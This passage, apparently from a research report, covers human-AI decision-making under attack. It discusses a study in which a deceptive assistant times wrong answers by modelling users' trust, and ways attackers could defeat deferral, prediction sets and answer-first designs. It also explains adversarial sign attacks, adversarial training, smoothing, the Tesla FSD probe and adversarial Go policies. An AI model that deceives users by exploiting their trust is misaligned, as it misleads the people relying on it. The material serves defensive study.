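People relied on their own knowledge in about a fifth of cases when the answer was wrong and a quarter when it was right. In those cases they rated right answers 5.76 and wrong ones 4.47, which Fan and colleagues take as a sign that knowledge offers some protection. But they were hardly more suspicious of wrong answers than people who went by the explanation, who rated them 4.53. The difference between the two groups came almost entirely from greater trust in right answers. Perhaps some of those who felt they knew the answer were mistaken, and the AI agreed with them.

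Participants trusted wrong answers about a point less on easy questions than on medium and hard ones (about 4.8 and 4.7). Fan and colleagues report that the most vulnerable participants were younger, had less formal education or already trusted AI highly, and that trust was easier to exploit in fact-heavy fields such as medicine and business than in mathematics or law. Explanations worked best when they resembled expert writing, with citations or statistics and a neutral tone. Flattery and displays of empathy usually worked less well. The ranking of individual combinations is much less certain, because the 8,200 ratings cover 126 combinations, which leaves about 65 ratings for each, only about 16 of them for right answers.

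Participants rated their trust but did not have to act on the answers, so the study can't give a value for r0. Their average rating was also only moderate, at 4.5 out of 7. The main result is that people could not tell right answers from wrong ones when both came with explanations in the same styles. This would be just as much of a problem with an honest model that makes a mistake and explains it fluently. It also means that an attacker needs to do little more to make wrong answers convincing.

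Participants' trust in each answer depended mainly on the explanation given with it, and little on earlier explanations. But trust fell when participants repeatedly caught errors, and recovered after a run of correct answers. In the formula for trust, f therefore has to count only the errors people notice.

### Work without an answer key

Trivia players learn the right answer within a minute, but in most work people discover errors late or never. Musaffar and colleagues see this as a serious limit on their attack, because the program needs an accurate record of who was right to predict whom people will trust. In their ethics statement, which defends making the method public, they call the attack "largely ineffective in real-world scenarios."

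That is probably right about this program, but it is less reassuring about deceptive assistants in general. Slow feedback deprives the attacker of information, but it also keeps the victims from discovering false answers. In the invented example, four false answers in a row on hard questions brought trust down to 0.45 by the fourth. If people discovered only one false answer in five, trust would still be about 0.59. The attacker would then gain little from careful timing, so it would hardly need a model of trust. Musaffar and colleagues suggest that the harm could be greater where feedback is slow, and in this respect their experiment tested the case most favourable to the victims.

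In other respects the game favoured the attacker. The program knew every right answer, which someone attacking a diagnostic tool usually would not. It also saw what each player thought before giving its own answer. Some real tools have the same information. At Penda Health's clinics, the safeguard of having clinicians enter their own diagnosis first would also let a compromised assistant see when they were unsure or already wrong.

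The students also had no one to ask for help. An organisation can compare an assistant's record across thousands of cases and many users, where a pattern that three players cannot see in 15 rounds may be obvious. Some evidence suggests that software could help. In *Detection of Adversarial Intent in Human-AI Teams Using LLMs*, Musaffar, Singh and Bullo (2026) gave language models the records of the same 25 teams. The better models told honest from deceptive stretches about 80% of the time, though not against an attacker who was trying to avoid detection. An honest assistant can also use an estimate of users' trust to help them. In *Adjust for Trust*, an assistant reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38% by arguing against its own advice when users seemed too trusting and supporting it when they seemed too sceptical.

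## Interfaces that help people catch AI errors

The designers of an AI tool cannot prevent all of its errors, but they can decide what users see and when. Researchers have tested four ways to stop people from following wrong answers: having them answer first, explaining the AI's answer, showing several possible answers, and handing over uncertain cases without any answer. All of these can also make people follow right answers less often, so r0 and r1 may fall together. By the joint-accuracy formula, a remedy that lowers r1 by d1 and r0 by d0 helps only if:

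(1 − a) · h · d0 > a · (1 − h) · d1

The person in the opening example is right 80% of the time alone. When the AI is right on 90% of cases, a remedy helps only if r0 falls more than 2.25 times as far as r1. If the AI's accuracy drops to 60%, r0 needs to fall only about 0.4 times as far as r1. A remedy that looks useless in an ordinary test may therefore be valuable after an attack or a change of hospital.

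### Do people and AI beat the better of the two?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64, where g is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores), but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Compared with the better of the two alone, people with AI did worse on tasks that involved choosing between fixed options (g = −0.27) and better on tasks that involved creating something (g = 0.19), though the gain could be due to chance.

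Combining people with AI beat either alone when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but fell short of the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues cite a study that used the same design for several tasks. In identifying birds, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 81%, and people with the AI 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was also right 73% of the time, but people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. The suggested explanation is that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves.

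This finding offers only limited reassurance about attacks that weaken the AI and leave the person as the stronger partner, because it compares whole tasks. People may have a fair idea of how good they are at recognising birds, but they have much less idea of which single case someone has tampered with. The nurses in the Ohio experiment were better than the algorithm on some of its worst cases and still let it mislead them.

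The loss might also have been specific to older systems. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect when limited to studies from 2022 and 2023. However, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) found a similar pattern to the original in 420 papers on generative AI. People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two performed better alone (g = −0.35). The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experiments had measured the AI alone. AI agents also selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but those studies may differ from the rest in other ways.

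### Answering before seeing the AI

People who commit to an answer before seeing the AI's can compare the two, and a disagreement gives them a reason to look again. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this design and two similar ones. They showed 199 online workers photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI picked the right ingredient to replace 75% of the time.

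Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it. The researchers pooled the last three designs and found no significant differences between them, so the results do not isolate the effect of answering first.

| Share who picked the right ingredient to replace | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Answer first, click or wait |
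|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI right (estimated) | 40% | 72% | 67% |
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The middle row is an estimate from the other two, based on the AI being wrong on a quarter of the questions. By this estimate, the three designs lost about 5 points when the AI was right and gained 19 when it was wrong, so the effects nearly cancelled out across all the questions. If the AI had been wrong half the time and people had behaved the same way, the net gain would have been about 7 points.

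On questions where the AI chose the wrong ingredient, participants using these designs still followed its choice 48% of the time, compared with 64% for those who saw it immediately. Participants using the designs also did much worse on these questions than people without AI.

Participants rated the three designs as more complex (2.95 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.64), and one design added 30 seconds to every question. Ratings of trust and preference were only slightly lower, and those differences could be due to chance. But the participants who trusted or liked their version most tended to do worst when the AI was wrong. A company that chooses an interface by user satisfaction might therefore choose the one that helps users catch the fewest errors.

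Buçinca and colleagues also report that people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more. When the AI was wrong, the share of fully correct replacements rose from 2 to 11% in this group and from 3 to 6% among the others. But the two groups improved by similar amounts, 21 and 17 points, at finding the right ingredient to remove.

### Explanations

An explanation is supposed to expose bad reasoning. In the meal experiment, it listed the ingredients the AI had recognised. Whenever the AI was wrong, the list omitted the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, although participants could see it in the photograph. Only 8% of the answers from people who saw the list immediately named that ingredient. The experiment had no group that saw suggestions without explanations, so it cannot show whether the explanations helped a little, did nothing or did harm.

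Explanations made no significant difference across the experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) reanalyses the same studies according to whether participants were told the right answer after each case. When people got explanations but not this feedback, they and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). When people got explanations and feedback, the pair tended to do better than either alone (g = 0.30), though the uncertainty range included zero.

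People plausibly have to see some errors before they can learn what a bad explanation looks like. But only 24 comparisons combined explanations with feedback, and none of the studies varied feedback at random. People who get no such feedback at work are more like the group that did worse.

Unfamiliar cases are a harder test. *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (Liu, Lai and Tan, 2021) used them to test three models. Two predicted whether a defendant would reoffend or break the terms of pretrial release. They were trained only on defendants aged at least 25 or 26, then tested on younger defendants as well. The third model guessed people's professions from short biographies and was trained only on the longer ones. Accuracy was about 10 points lower on the unfamiliar defendants and 7 points lower on the unfamiliar biographies.

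Some participants saw which details had counted for or against a prediction. Others could also change those details, for instance by making a defendant older, and see how the prediction changed. The interactive version did not improve participants' decisions, although they tended to find the AI more useful with it. Those who used it to judge defendants were more likely to focus on age and race, and made more mistakes when they disagreed with the AI.

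When judging defendants, people followed wrong predictions less often on unfamiliar cases than on familiar ones, but they also agreed with the AI less often overall on the unfamiliar cases. With the biographies, they agreed with it more often on unfamiliar cases. The explanations may have been of little use here because they showed which details influenced the model's predictions, but not that its training data included no one as young as the defendant. These models were also simple enough for the researchers to show exactly how they worked, whereas a language model's explanation is just more generated text.

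### Sets of possible answers

An AI can also show a short list of answers and let the person choose. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that makes the list longer when the model is less certain, so that it contains the right answer at a rate chosen in advance.

#### How the method works

Developers take a set of calibration cases, which have known answers and played no part in training the model. They give each case a score:

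score = 1 − the model's probability for the true label

A score near 0 means the model was confident of the truth, and a score near 1 means it had almost ruled it out. Developers then sort the scores from smallest to largest. With n calibration cases and an error target α, the threshold is the k-th smallest score, where:

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up to a whole number

With 99 cases and a 10% error target, k is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. For a new case, the model scores every possible label in the same way, and the set contains every label that scores at or below the threshold.

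If the 90th smallest score is 0.8, the set contains every label to which the model assigns a probability of at least 20%. If the model is given a photograph of a rash and assigns 55% to eczema, 30% to psoriasis and 15% to ringworm, the user sees eczema and psoriasis. If it assigns 95% to eczema, the user sees only eczema.

The set is guaranteed to contain the true label at least 90% of the time on average. To show this, we rank the new case's score for its true label along with the 99 calibration scores. If the new case comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places. The set contains the true label if that score is in one of the lowest 90 places. The guarantee doesn't require an accurate model, though a poor one will produce larger sets.

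The formal condition is exchangeability, which means that the calibration cases and the new case were equally likely to arrive in any order. Even when this holds, the 90% is only an average. The sets could contain the correct answer for all of the easiest 80% of cases but only half of the rest. The rate also depends on which calibration cases the developers drew. With 99 cases, its standard deviation is about 3 percentage points, so one hospital might get 87% and another 93%.

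#### After a shift or an attack

The guarantee fails when new cases no longer resemble the calibration cases. If a new camera raises the true label's score above 0.8 in a quarter of cases, the sets contain the truth only 75% of the time, while the screen still shows 90%. An attacker can do more damage by lowering the true label's probability below 20% and raising a wrong label's to 95%. The user then sees a single wrong answer, and the display looks the same as it does when the model is most certain.

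Developers can restore the guarantee after a shift by recalculating the threshold with labelled cases from the new conditions. Mammography vendors already do something similar, for example by setting new thresholds for the upgraded Scottish scanners. If only the mix of cases has changed, developers can give more weight to calibration cases of the types that have become more common.

Raising the threshold can protect prediction sets against tampering. If an attacker can increase the true label's score by at most 0.05, a threshold of 0.85 instead of 0.8 keeps the true label in at least 90% of the sets. But someone has to prove that limit for the specific model, and tiny changes to an image can change an ordinary model's probabilities a lot. A higher threshold also makes the sets larger, and larger sets seem to help people less.

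#### Whether the sets help people

Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, ran a randomised trial in which 450 paid participants identified objects shown for 0.22 seconds, emotions in Reddit comments, or the type of person, place or thing named by a highlighted part of a sentence. One group had no help, another always saw the model's three most likely labels, and a third saw conformal sets. Both kinds of set included the correct label at nearly the same rate, between 92 and 98% depending on the task, but the conformal sets averaged only 1.7 to 2.5 labels.

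Participants given conformal sets were more accurate than those given three labels on all three tasks (p = 0.01, 0.02 and below 0.001), and more accurate than those given no help. On the emotions task they were right 59.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for those given three labels. The sets saved a significant amount of time only on the names task.

The trial does not show that a set of answers is better than a single answer, because no group saw just one. On the emotions and names tasks, the model's first guess alone was more accurate than people with either kind of help, which fits the losses in the meta-analysis. On the emotions task, that guess was right 67% of the time.

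The main results also do not separate sets that contained the correct label from those that missed it. The closest evidence comes from kinds of object that the model often got wrong, such as bandages and batteries. On these, people with conformal sets tended to do worse than people without help. Sets with a single label helped most, so a forged single-label set could do particular harm.

The researchers told participants how often the sets contained the right answer, and participants chose from the conformal sets at about that rate. On the emotions task, both figures were 92%. Going outside the set the other 8% of the time helps only if the set is wrong in those cases, so the matching rates don't show that participants knew when to trust it. Participants also learned the right answer after every question, which gave them a chance to discover the model's weaknesses.

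In a follow-up with 50 more people, accuracy fell from 59.1% to 56.9% when the sets averaged 2.77 labels instead of 2.49. The difference is small and the researchers did not test whether it could be due to chance, but it suggests that a safer threshold might reduce accuracy.

The best way for an expert to use a prediction set is also underdefined, as *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out. A doctor whose own diagnosis is missing from the set knows how often such sets omit the correct diagnosis on average, but not whether this one does.

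### Handing uncertain cases to the person

An AI can also withhold an answer that is likely to be wrong and leave the case to the person. Computer simulations of this approach usually assume that people then decide as they would have without AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested that assumption with 259 clinicians.

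The clinicians read cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and decided whether to treat each of three possible causes: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They did three cases without AI and then six with it. Half the clinicians, chosen at random, saw all of the AI's predictions. When a prediction was wrong, and occasionally when it was right, the other half saw a message that the model deferred to them.

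| Decisions on predictions picked for withholding | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions eliminated the increase in unneeded treatments but did not reduce the increase in missed ones. The remaining gap in overall accuracy (55% versus 62%) could be due to chance, but the increase in missed treatments was statistically significant. In these patients, a missed treatment may do more harm than an unneeded one.

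The clinicians may have taken the lack of an AI prediction for pneumonia as a sign that the patient did not have it, although they had confirmed beforehand that a missing prediction did not mean this. Or the conditions with visible predictions may have come to mind more easily. All participants did the cases without AI first, so practice or tiredness could also have affected the comparison with those cases.

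The main results leave out the correct predictions that the AI showed to everyone, so they do not show how much would be lost if a more cautious system withheld good advice. Clinicians rated the cases as slightly harder when the AI deferred (1.27 on a four-point scale, compared with 1.17 without AI).

A system in actual use would probably do worse. The researchers used the true diagnoses to choose which predictions to withhold, so they caught every error. A real system must rely on signs such as its own uncertainty, and would still show mistakes made with high confidence.

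Experience with decision-support software might help. Among the 78 clinicians who had used it before, accuracy returned to its level without AI, while the other 181 recovered only 3 of the 12 points they had lost. But the experienced group was also older and included more physicians. What the message says matters too. In a wildlife conservation task, *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) found that telling people the AI had deferred and showing them its prediction had separate effects on their accuracy. Designers of approval prompts, which ask a person to confirm an AI agent's next action, face a similar choice of what to show.

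### If someone attacks the safeguard

None of these experiments on the four remedies included an attacker who knew about the safeguard and tried to defeat it. The closest is the 2026 experiment by Fan and colleagues on persuasive explanations, in which people who relied on the explanation trusted wrong answers about as much as right ones.

Cresswell and colleagues suggest that keeping a person involved may be the most robust defence against adversarial inputs, because such inputs by definition do not fool people. They did not test this, and it holds only for changes too small to affect what a person sees. Other changes can fool people, as when the radiologists in Pittsburgh missed more than half of the forged mammograms before training. A person can also follow the AI even when the input looks normal, as participants did when they could see the missing ingredient on the plate.

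Having users answer before they see the AI's answer can help an attacker like the one in the trivia game, unless designers hide the user's answer from the AI until it has given its own. Deferral, in which the AI hands a case to a person, is harder to protect if it depends on the AI's uncertainty. An attacker can prevent the handover by making the model confident in a wrong answer, or overwhelm reviewers by making it unsure about thousands of harmless cases.

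## Driver assistance and altered road signs

Many new cars read road signs with a camera behind the windscreen and show the speed limit, or a stop sign ahead, on the dashboard. Some also steer, accelerate and brake, but the driver stays responsible and has to step in when the software makes a mistake. Unlike a radiologist, who can look at a mammogram twice, a driver may have only a few seconds to notice and correct an error.

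### How a small change moves a classifier's output

An image classifier gives each possible label a score and picks the highest. In the simplest kind, a linear classifier, the lead of "stop sign" over "speed limit" is a weighted sum of the pixel values:

lead = w1·x1 + w2·x2 + … + wn·xn

Suppose an attacker may change each value by at most ε. The most damaging choice is to lower every value that has a positive weight and raise every value that has a negative one. The lead then falls by:

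drop = ε(|w1| + |w2| + … + |wn|)

In an invented example, the picture consists of 150,000 values between 0 and 1, every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and ε is 1/255, a single step of brightness. The attack lowers the lead by about 5.9, so the model classifies a stop sign with a lead of 4 as a speed limit sign. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the lead by only about 0.015. A model can therefore be reliable under ordinary camera noise and still be easy to attack.

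Neural networks respond roughly linearly to small enough changes in their input. An attacker with a copy of the network can calculate its gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would raise or lower the network's error. The attacker changes every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the error, recalculates the gradient and repeats. In a transfer attack, an attacker without a copy runs the same procedure on a similar public model and hopes that the result also fools the target.

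### Stickers, posters and projected light

An attacker can alter a road sign but not each pixel that a car's camera records, so the altered sign has to work after printing, at different distances and angles, and in different light. Researchers therefore usually confine the change to a sticker or a poster, let it be as conspicuous as necessary, and search for the pattern that causes the most errors on average across many views of the sign.

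*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, by Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), distinguishes hiding attacks, which stop the software from detecting a real sign, from appearing attacks, which make it detect a sign that isn't there. Attackers can also try to make the software mistake one sign for another, as *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) did with printed speed limit signs. The alterations were meant to be hard for people to see, and the signs consistently fooled the sign reader of one commercial car in real driving. Other researchers have used shadows, infrared lasers and projectors. A projected pattern disappears when the attacker switches off the projector, so it may leave no evidence.

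A driver can usually still read a stop sign with stickers on it, so attacks of this kind leave the driver's own ability (h in the joint-accuracy formula) almost unchanged. This differs from a forged mammogram with the tumour erased, which can also mislead the radiologist. Altered signs do harm if the driver relies on the dashboard or the car responds to the sign automatically.

### Adversarial training

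Ordinary training adjusts a model to lower its average loss, a number that is high when the model gives the right label a low probability. Adversarial training instead lowers the loss on the worst version of each image that an attacker could make:

minimise over θ: the average, over training cases (x, y), of [ the maximum, over all δ with every |δi| ≤ ε, of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, δ for the attacker's change to the image x, y for the right label and L for the loss. The maximisation in the square brackets is the attack, and the minimisation outside them is the training.

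Developers cannot check every possible δ, so they search for a bad one with repeated gradient steps:

new δ = clip(δ + α · sign(gradient of L with respect to δ))

Each step moves every pixel by a small amount α in the direction that raises the loss. The clip function then cuts back any change larger than ε. For example, a developer might take ten steps of 2/255 with ε at 8/255. The developer then trains the model on the altered image with its correct label and repeats the process with the next batch. Ten attack steps make training take roughly eleven times as much computation.

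The public leaderboard RobustBench compares defended models on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as cats and lorries. In its main CIFAR-10 ranking, an attacker can change each colour value in a photograph by up to 8/255, about 3% of the brightness range.

| Model | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0% |
| Adversarial training, 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
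| Leading entry in April 2026 (published in 2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Protecting the 2018 model lowered its accuracy on unaltered images by nearly 8 points. The leading entry seems to lose only about one point, but it is a much larger network than the undefended model in the table, and its developers trained it with an extra 300 million synthetic images. The same network with the same data and ordinary training would probably beat 94.78%, so the protection is likely to lower accuracy by more than one point.

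Even this model fails on about one image in four when attacked, on a task far easier than interpreting a street scene. The true failure rate may be higher, because a better attack may find errors that the first one missed. A rival entry called MeanSparse scored 75.28% against the leaderboard's standard attacks, which would have put it first, but only 73.10% against a stronger attack. The score of a 2020 defence similarly fell from 18.5% to 7.4%.

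### Randomised smoothing

The other main defence provides a mathematical guarantee. The system makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common label. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

Let pA be the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label, and pB the probability that it gets the runner-up. The vote cannot change as long as the attacker's alteration is smaller than the certified radius:

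R = (σ/2)(z(pA) − z(pB))

where z is the inverse of the normal distribution function, so z(0.9) is 1.28 and z(0.1) is −1.28. With σ = 0.25, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the radius is 0.125 × 2.56, or about 0.32. This is a straight-line distance: the square root of the sum of all the squared pixel changes.

The formula assumes the worst possible classifier. If an attacker alters the image by a distance d, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves by d. When the noise is normally distributed, this can lower the z-value of the winner's probability at most to z(pA) − d/σ and raise the runner-up's at most to z(pB) + d/σ. These two limits are equal when d reaches R, which in the example gives both labels a probability of 0.5. Beyond R, the runner-up could overtake the winner.

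More noise does not always give more protection. Doubling σ to 0.5 would double the radius if the votes stayed the same, but noisier copies are harder to classify. If pA fell to 0.75 and pB rose to 0.25, the radius would be 0.34, barely larger than before.

The method is also slow. Nobody knows pA exactly, so the system has to estimate it cautiously from many votes. With 1,000 copies of each image and a camera that takes 20 pictures a second, a car would have to run its classifier 20,000 times a second.

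### Attacks and conditions outside the limit

A radius of 0.32 allows only a small change. Spread evenly over a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the change is about a fifth of one brightness step per colour value. A sticker that turns 100 of those pixels from black to white changes the image by a distance of 17.3, about 54 times the radius. It also changes every pixel it covers by more than the 8/255 limit used in adversarial training. Developers can train a model on stickers instead, but they have to guess the stickers' size and position, and a model that resists one kind of attack can still fail against another. Go programs trained against known attacks have also failed against others.

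Fog and low sun change the whole image by more than either defence allows for. The smoothing guarantee still holds in fog, but it means only that small changes to the foggy image won't change the system's answer, even if that answer is wrong, as when the system mistakes a lorry for open road.

### Sign attacks on commercial cars

Most research on altered signs has tested attacks on academic models. Wang and colleagues tried them on four cars from model years 2023 and 2024. To protect the manufacturers, they list five models (the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson) without revealing which one they did not test. Car 1 could recognise only stop signs, Cars 3 and 4 only speed limit signs, and Car 2 both.

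The team chose three published hiding attacks that had already worked on models other than the one each was built on. None of the original code was public, so they rebuilt the attacks, making two versions of each with different public models. They put the altered signs on a car park roof on sunny afternoons and drove towards them at 5 mph, three times for each combination. An attack succeeded if the car failed to show the sign when the driver needed it, either before passing a stop sign or on passing a speed limit sign.

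| Attack | Transfer success in the original paper | Car 1, stop sign | Car 2, stop sign | Cars 2, 3 and 4, speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 (2018) | 18.9% | 0 of 2 versions | 1 of 2 | 0 of 6 tests |
| SIB (2019) | 46.1% | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 6 |
| FTE (2022) | 89.8% | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 6 |

Of the 30 combinations, 28 failed on every run and two succeeded on every run, an overall success rate of 6.7%. The original papers reported an average of 51.6%. FTE, which had the best published results and had fooled an unnamed commercial car, failed on every run. Laboratory results could also understate an attack's effect. RP2 had the weakest published results, but one of its two versions hid the stop sign from Car 2 on all three runs.

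#### Cars that remember a sign

Part of the explanation may be that some cars keep signs in memory. The researchers showed each parked car a normal sign for one or three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove the car past the spot where the sign had been. Cars 2, 3 and 4 still responded to the missing sign every time. Ordinary object tracking, which follows an object from one video frame to the next, typically loses a hidden object within about three seconds, but these cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed its position.

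A hiding attack on such a car has to work during the whole approach, because one clear detection is enough for the car to remember the sign. An appearing attack has to work only once. Wang and colleagues divide the approach into m stretches, each just long enough for the car to memorise a sign. If f1 to fm are the attack's success rates in these stretches, then:

success of a hiding attack = f1 × f2 × … × fm

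success of an appearing attack = 1 − (1 − f1)(1 − f2)…(1 − fm)

Suppose an attack has an independent 50% chance of success in each of five stretches. A hiding attack, which must succeed in all five, works 3% of the time, while an appearing attack, which needs to succeed only once, works 97% of the time. The usual academic measure, the average success rate over video frames, would be 50% for both.

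The researchers then applied these formulas to academic models that the attacker knows completely, at speeds of 25 to 35 mph. RP2's success rate fell from 56.8% by the usual measure to 6.6%, FTE's from 47.5% to 5.2% and SIB's from 87.1% to 45.1%. The appearing version of SIB reached 87.6%. An earlier refinement to appearing attacks had seemed to improve them substantially, but it raised the success rate only from 98.2% to 100%.

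Multiplying the rates treats the result on each stretch as independent of the others. But a sticker that fools a model at 20 metres is probably more likely to fool it at 15 metres too, so the formula may make hiding attacks look harder than they are.

Memory also cannot explain all of the results on the real cars. Car 1 showed no sign of memory, yet all six attacks on its stop-sign recognition failed. Car 2 did have memory, and it was the only car that any attack worked on. Differences between the cars' recognition models must matter too, but the manufacturers do not publish them.

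#### How far the results reach

The low speed of the test probably made the real cars harder to fool. A car that can read a sign from 30 metres away has about 13 seconds to do so at 5 mph, but just over two at 30 mph. Suppose that memorising a sign takes one second and that an attack works in 90% of one-second stretches. By the formula, the attack then hides the sign on 24% of approaches at 5 mph and on 79% at 30 mph.

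Each combination was also run only three times, and an attack that works half the time would fail all three runs in one case out of eight.

Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-reading cars sold in the United States in 2023. They counted every car sold by all five brands, including the one they did not test, and assumed that all of a manufacturer's models read signs in the same way. The figure is therefore better read as an optimistic estimate than as a minimum.

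More importantly, the team tested only hiding attacks on the cars, so the 6.7% does not cover fake signs, which their analysis suggests are the greater threat to a car with a memory. A phantom stop sign could make a car brake sharply if it acts on signs by itself. If it only displays them, the driver can look up and see that there is no sign.

### Poor visibility without an attacker

Fog, dust and low sun are far more common than doctored signs. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has been investigating since October 2024 how Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software performs in these conditions. FSD steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must supervise it at all times. It relies entirely on cameras. When Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021, it added software meant to detect when the cameras' view is poor and warn the driver.

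NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's FSD software opened with four crash reports and covered nine crashes, one of them fatal, by the time its first stage ended in March 2026 (*FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2026). In the crashes the agency reviewed, the software did not recognise common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until just before impact. Tesla's replies revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each of them FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

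Tesla began work on an improved detection system in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023. By Tesla's own analysis, the improvement might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the improved system or which cars had it.

The agency then upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* (Chakraborty, 2026) explains is required before it can seek a recall. The analysis covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles, up from 2.4 million. On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests for information, with answers due by 12 August. In mid-October, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) still described the analysis as current. An open investigation does not mean that NHTSA has found the software defective.

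Nine crashes do not give a crash rate, and there may have been more, because Tesla's records did not allow a consistent search for crashes with FSD engaged. People also crash in fog without FSD, so investigators would have to compare it with manual driving in similar conditions to find out whether it makes crashes more likely. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asks for the monthly mileage of Tesla's cars in each driving mode, which would help, but not for a breakdown by weather.

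Tesla's software for detecting poor visibility has a threshold. If Tesla sets it too low, drivers get warnings on clear days and the car may slow down for no reason, and if it is too high, the warning comes late or never. NHTSA has asked how often the detector was right and wrong in tests, and what Tesla gave up when it reduced false alarms and unnecessary braking. It also asked why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, and whether anyone tested how this affected drivers.

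### How much warning a driver needs

An alert is useful only if it leaves time to act. If a car is heading for a stationary obstacle at speed v, and the driver takes T seconds to take over and then brakes with deceleration b, the alert must come at least this long before the car would hit it:

warning needed = T + v/(2b)

At 65 mph, with hard braking on a dry road (7 metres per second squared), the second term is about 2.1 seconds.

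| Time to take over | Warning needed | Distance from the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 3.1 seconds | 90 metres |
| 2.5 seconds | 4.6 seconds | 133 metres |
| 7 seconds | 9.1 seconds | 264 metres |

In driving simulator experiments, average takeover times are typically two to three seconds after an alert, but some drivers take much longer. People also tend to react faster to a sound or vibration than to a purely visual alert, so the missing chime is a concern. A system designed for the average driver would leave too little time for roughly the slower half, and an alert immediately before impact would be too late for everyone.

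Those experiments mostly measure how fast people respond to a clear signal. In several of the FSD crashes there may have been no signal, so the driver would have had to notice the danger by watching the road. NHTSA writes that the drivers may not have known that conditions had become too difficult for the software, or that they had to avoid the hazard themselves. Drivers take the lack of a warning to mean that everything is fine, which can mislead them in the same way that a green light from a clinical tool can mislead a clinician when the tool has missed a wrong diagnosis.

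Poor visibility is harder for a driver to compensate for than an altered sign. A driver who looks up can read a stop sign through the stickers, but glare that blinds the cameras may also blind the driver. When it does, the driver and the software fail in the same situations, so supervision is least useful when the software most needs correcting.

Drivers' expectations of the software also affect whether they watch the road. In its letter, the agency asks Tesla whether 15 public statements are accurate, including Elon Musk's claim that FSD "can operate in all conditions" and a video he shared of a driver making espresso at the wheel. It also asks for any research on how drivers' hand positions and other activities affect their reaction times.

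The crash reports cannot show how reliably drivers take over in fog, because successful takeovers produce no crash report. An extreme failure to take over may have occurred in Fairfield, California, on 13 October 2026, when a Tesla drove through a motorway closure marked with cones and flares and seriously injured two police officers in a parked car. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD engaged. Digital Trends reports that investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active or that poor visibility played any part.

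A car can depend less on its driver by slowing down as soon as its view gets worse. At 40 mph, a driver who takes 2.5 seconds to respond needs about 68 metres to stop instead of 133. The software must still detect the poor visibility, which it failed to do in some of the crashes. But the car can slow down at the first sign of trouble, before the evidence is strong enough to justify an alarm.

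## Game-playing agents and robots with unfamiliar partners

When an agent acts alongside others, their actions are part of its input, and they react to what it does. An opponent who plays to confuse the agent supplies adversarial inputs, and a teammate who plays differently from the agent's training partners creates a distribution shift.

### Opponents that beat superhuman Go programs

Go is a board game in which two players place stones and capture groups by surrounding them. The program KataGo plays it far better than any person. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an attacking program solely to beat KataGo. The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it played ordinary Go badly. It let KataGo build a ring of stones around one of the attacker's groups and then surrounded the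 ring. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it. The attack also worked on other strong Go programs, and human experts learned to carry it out without a computer's help.

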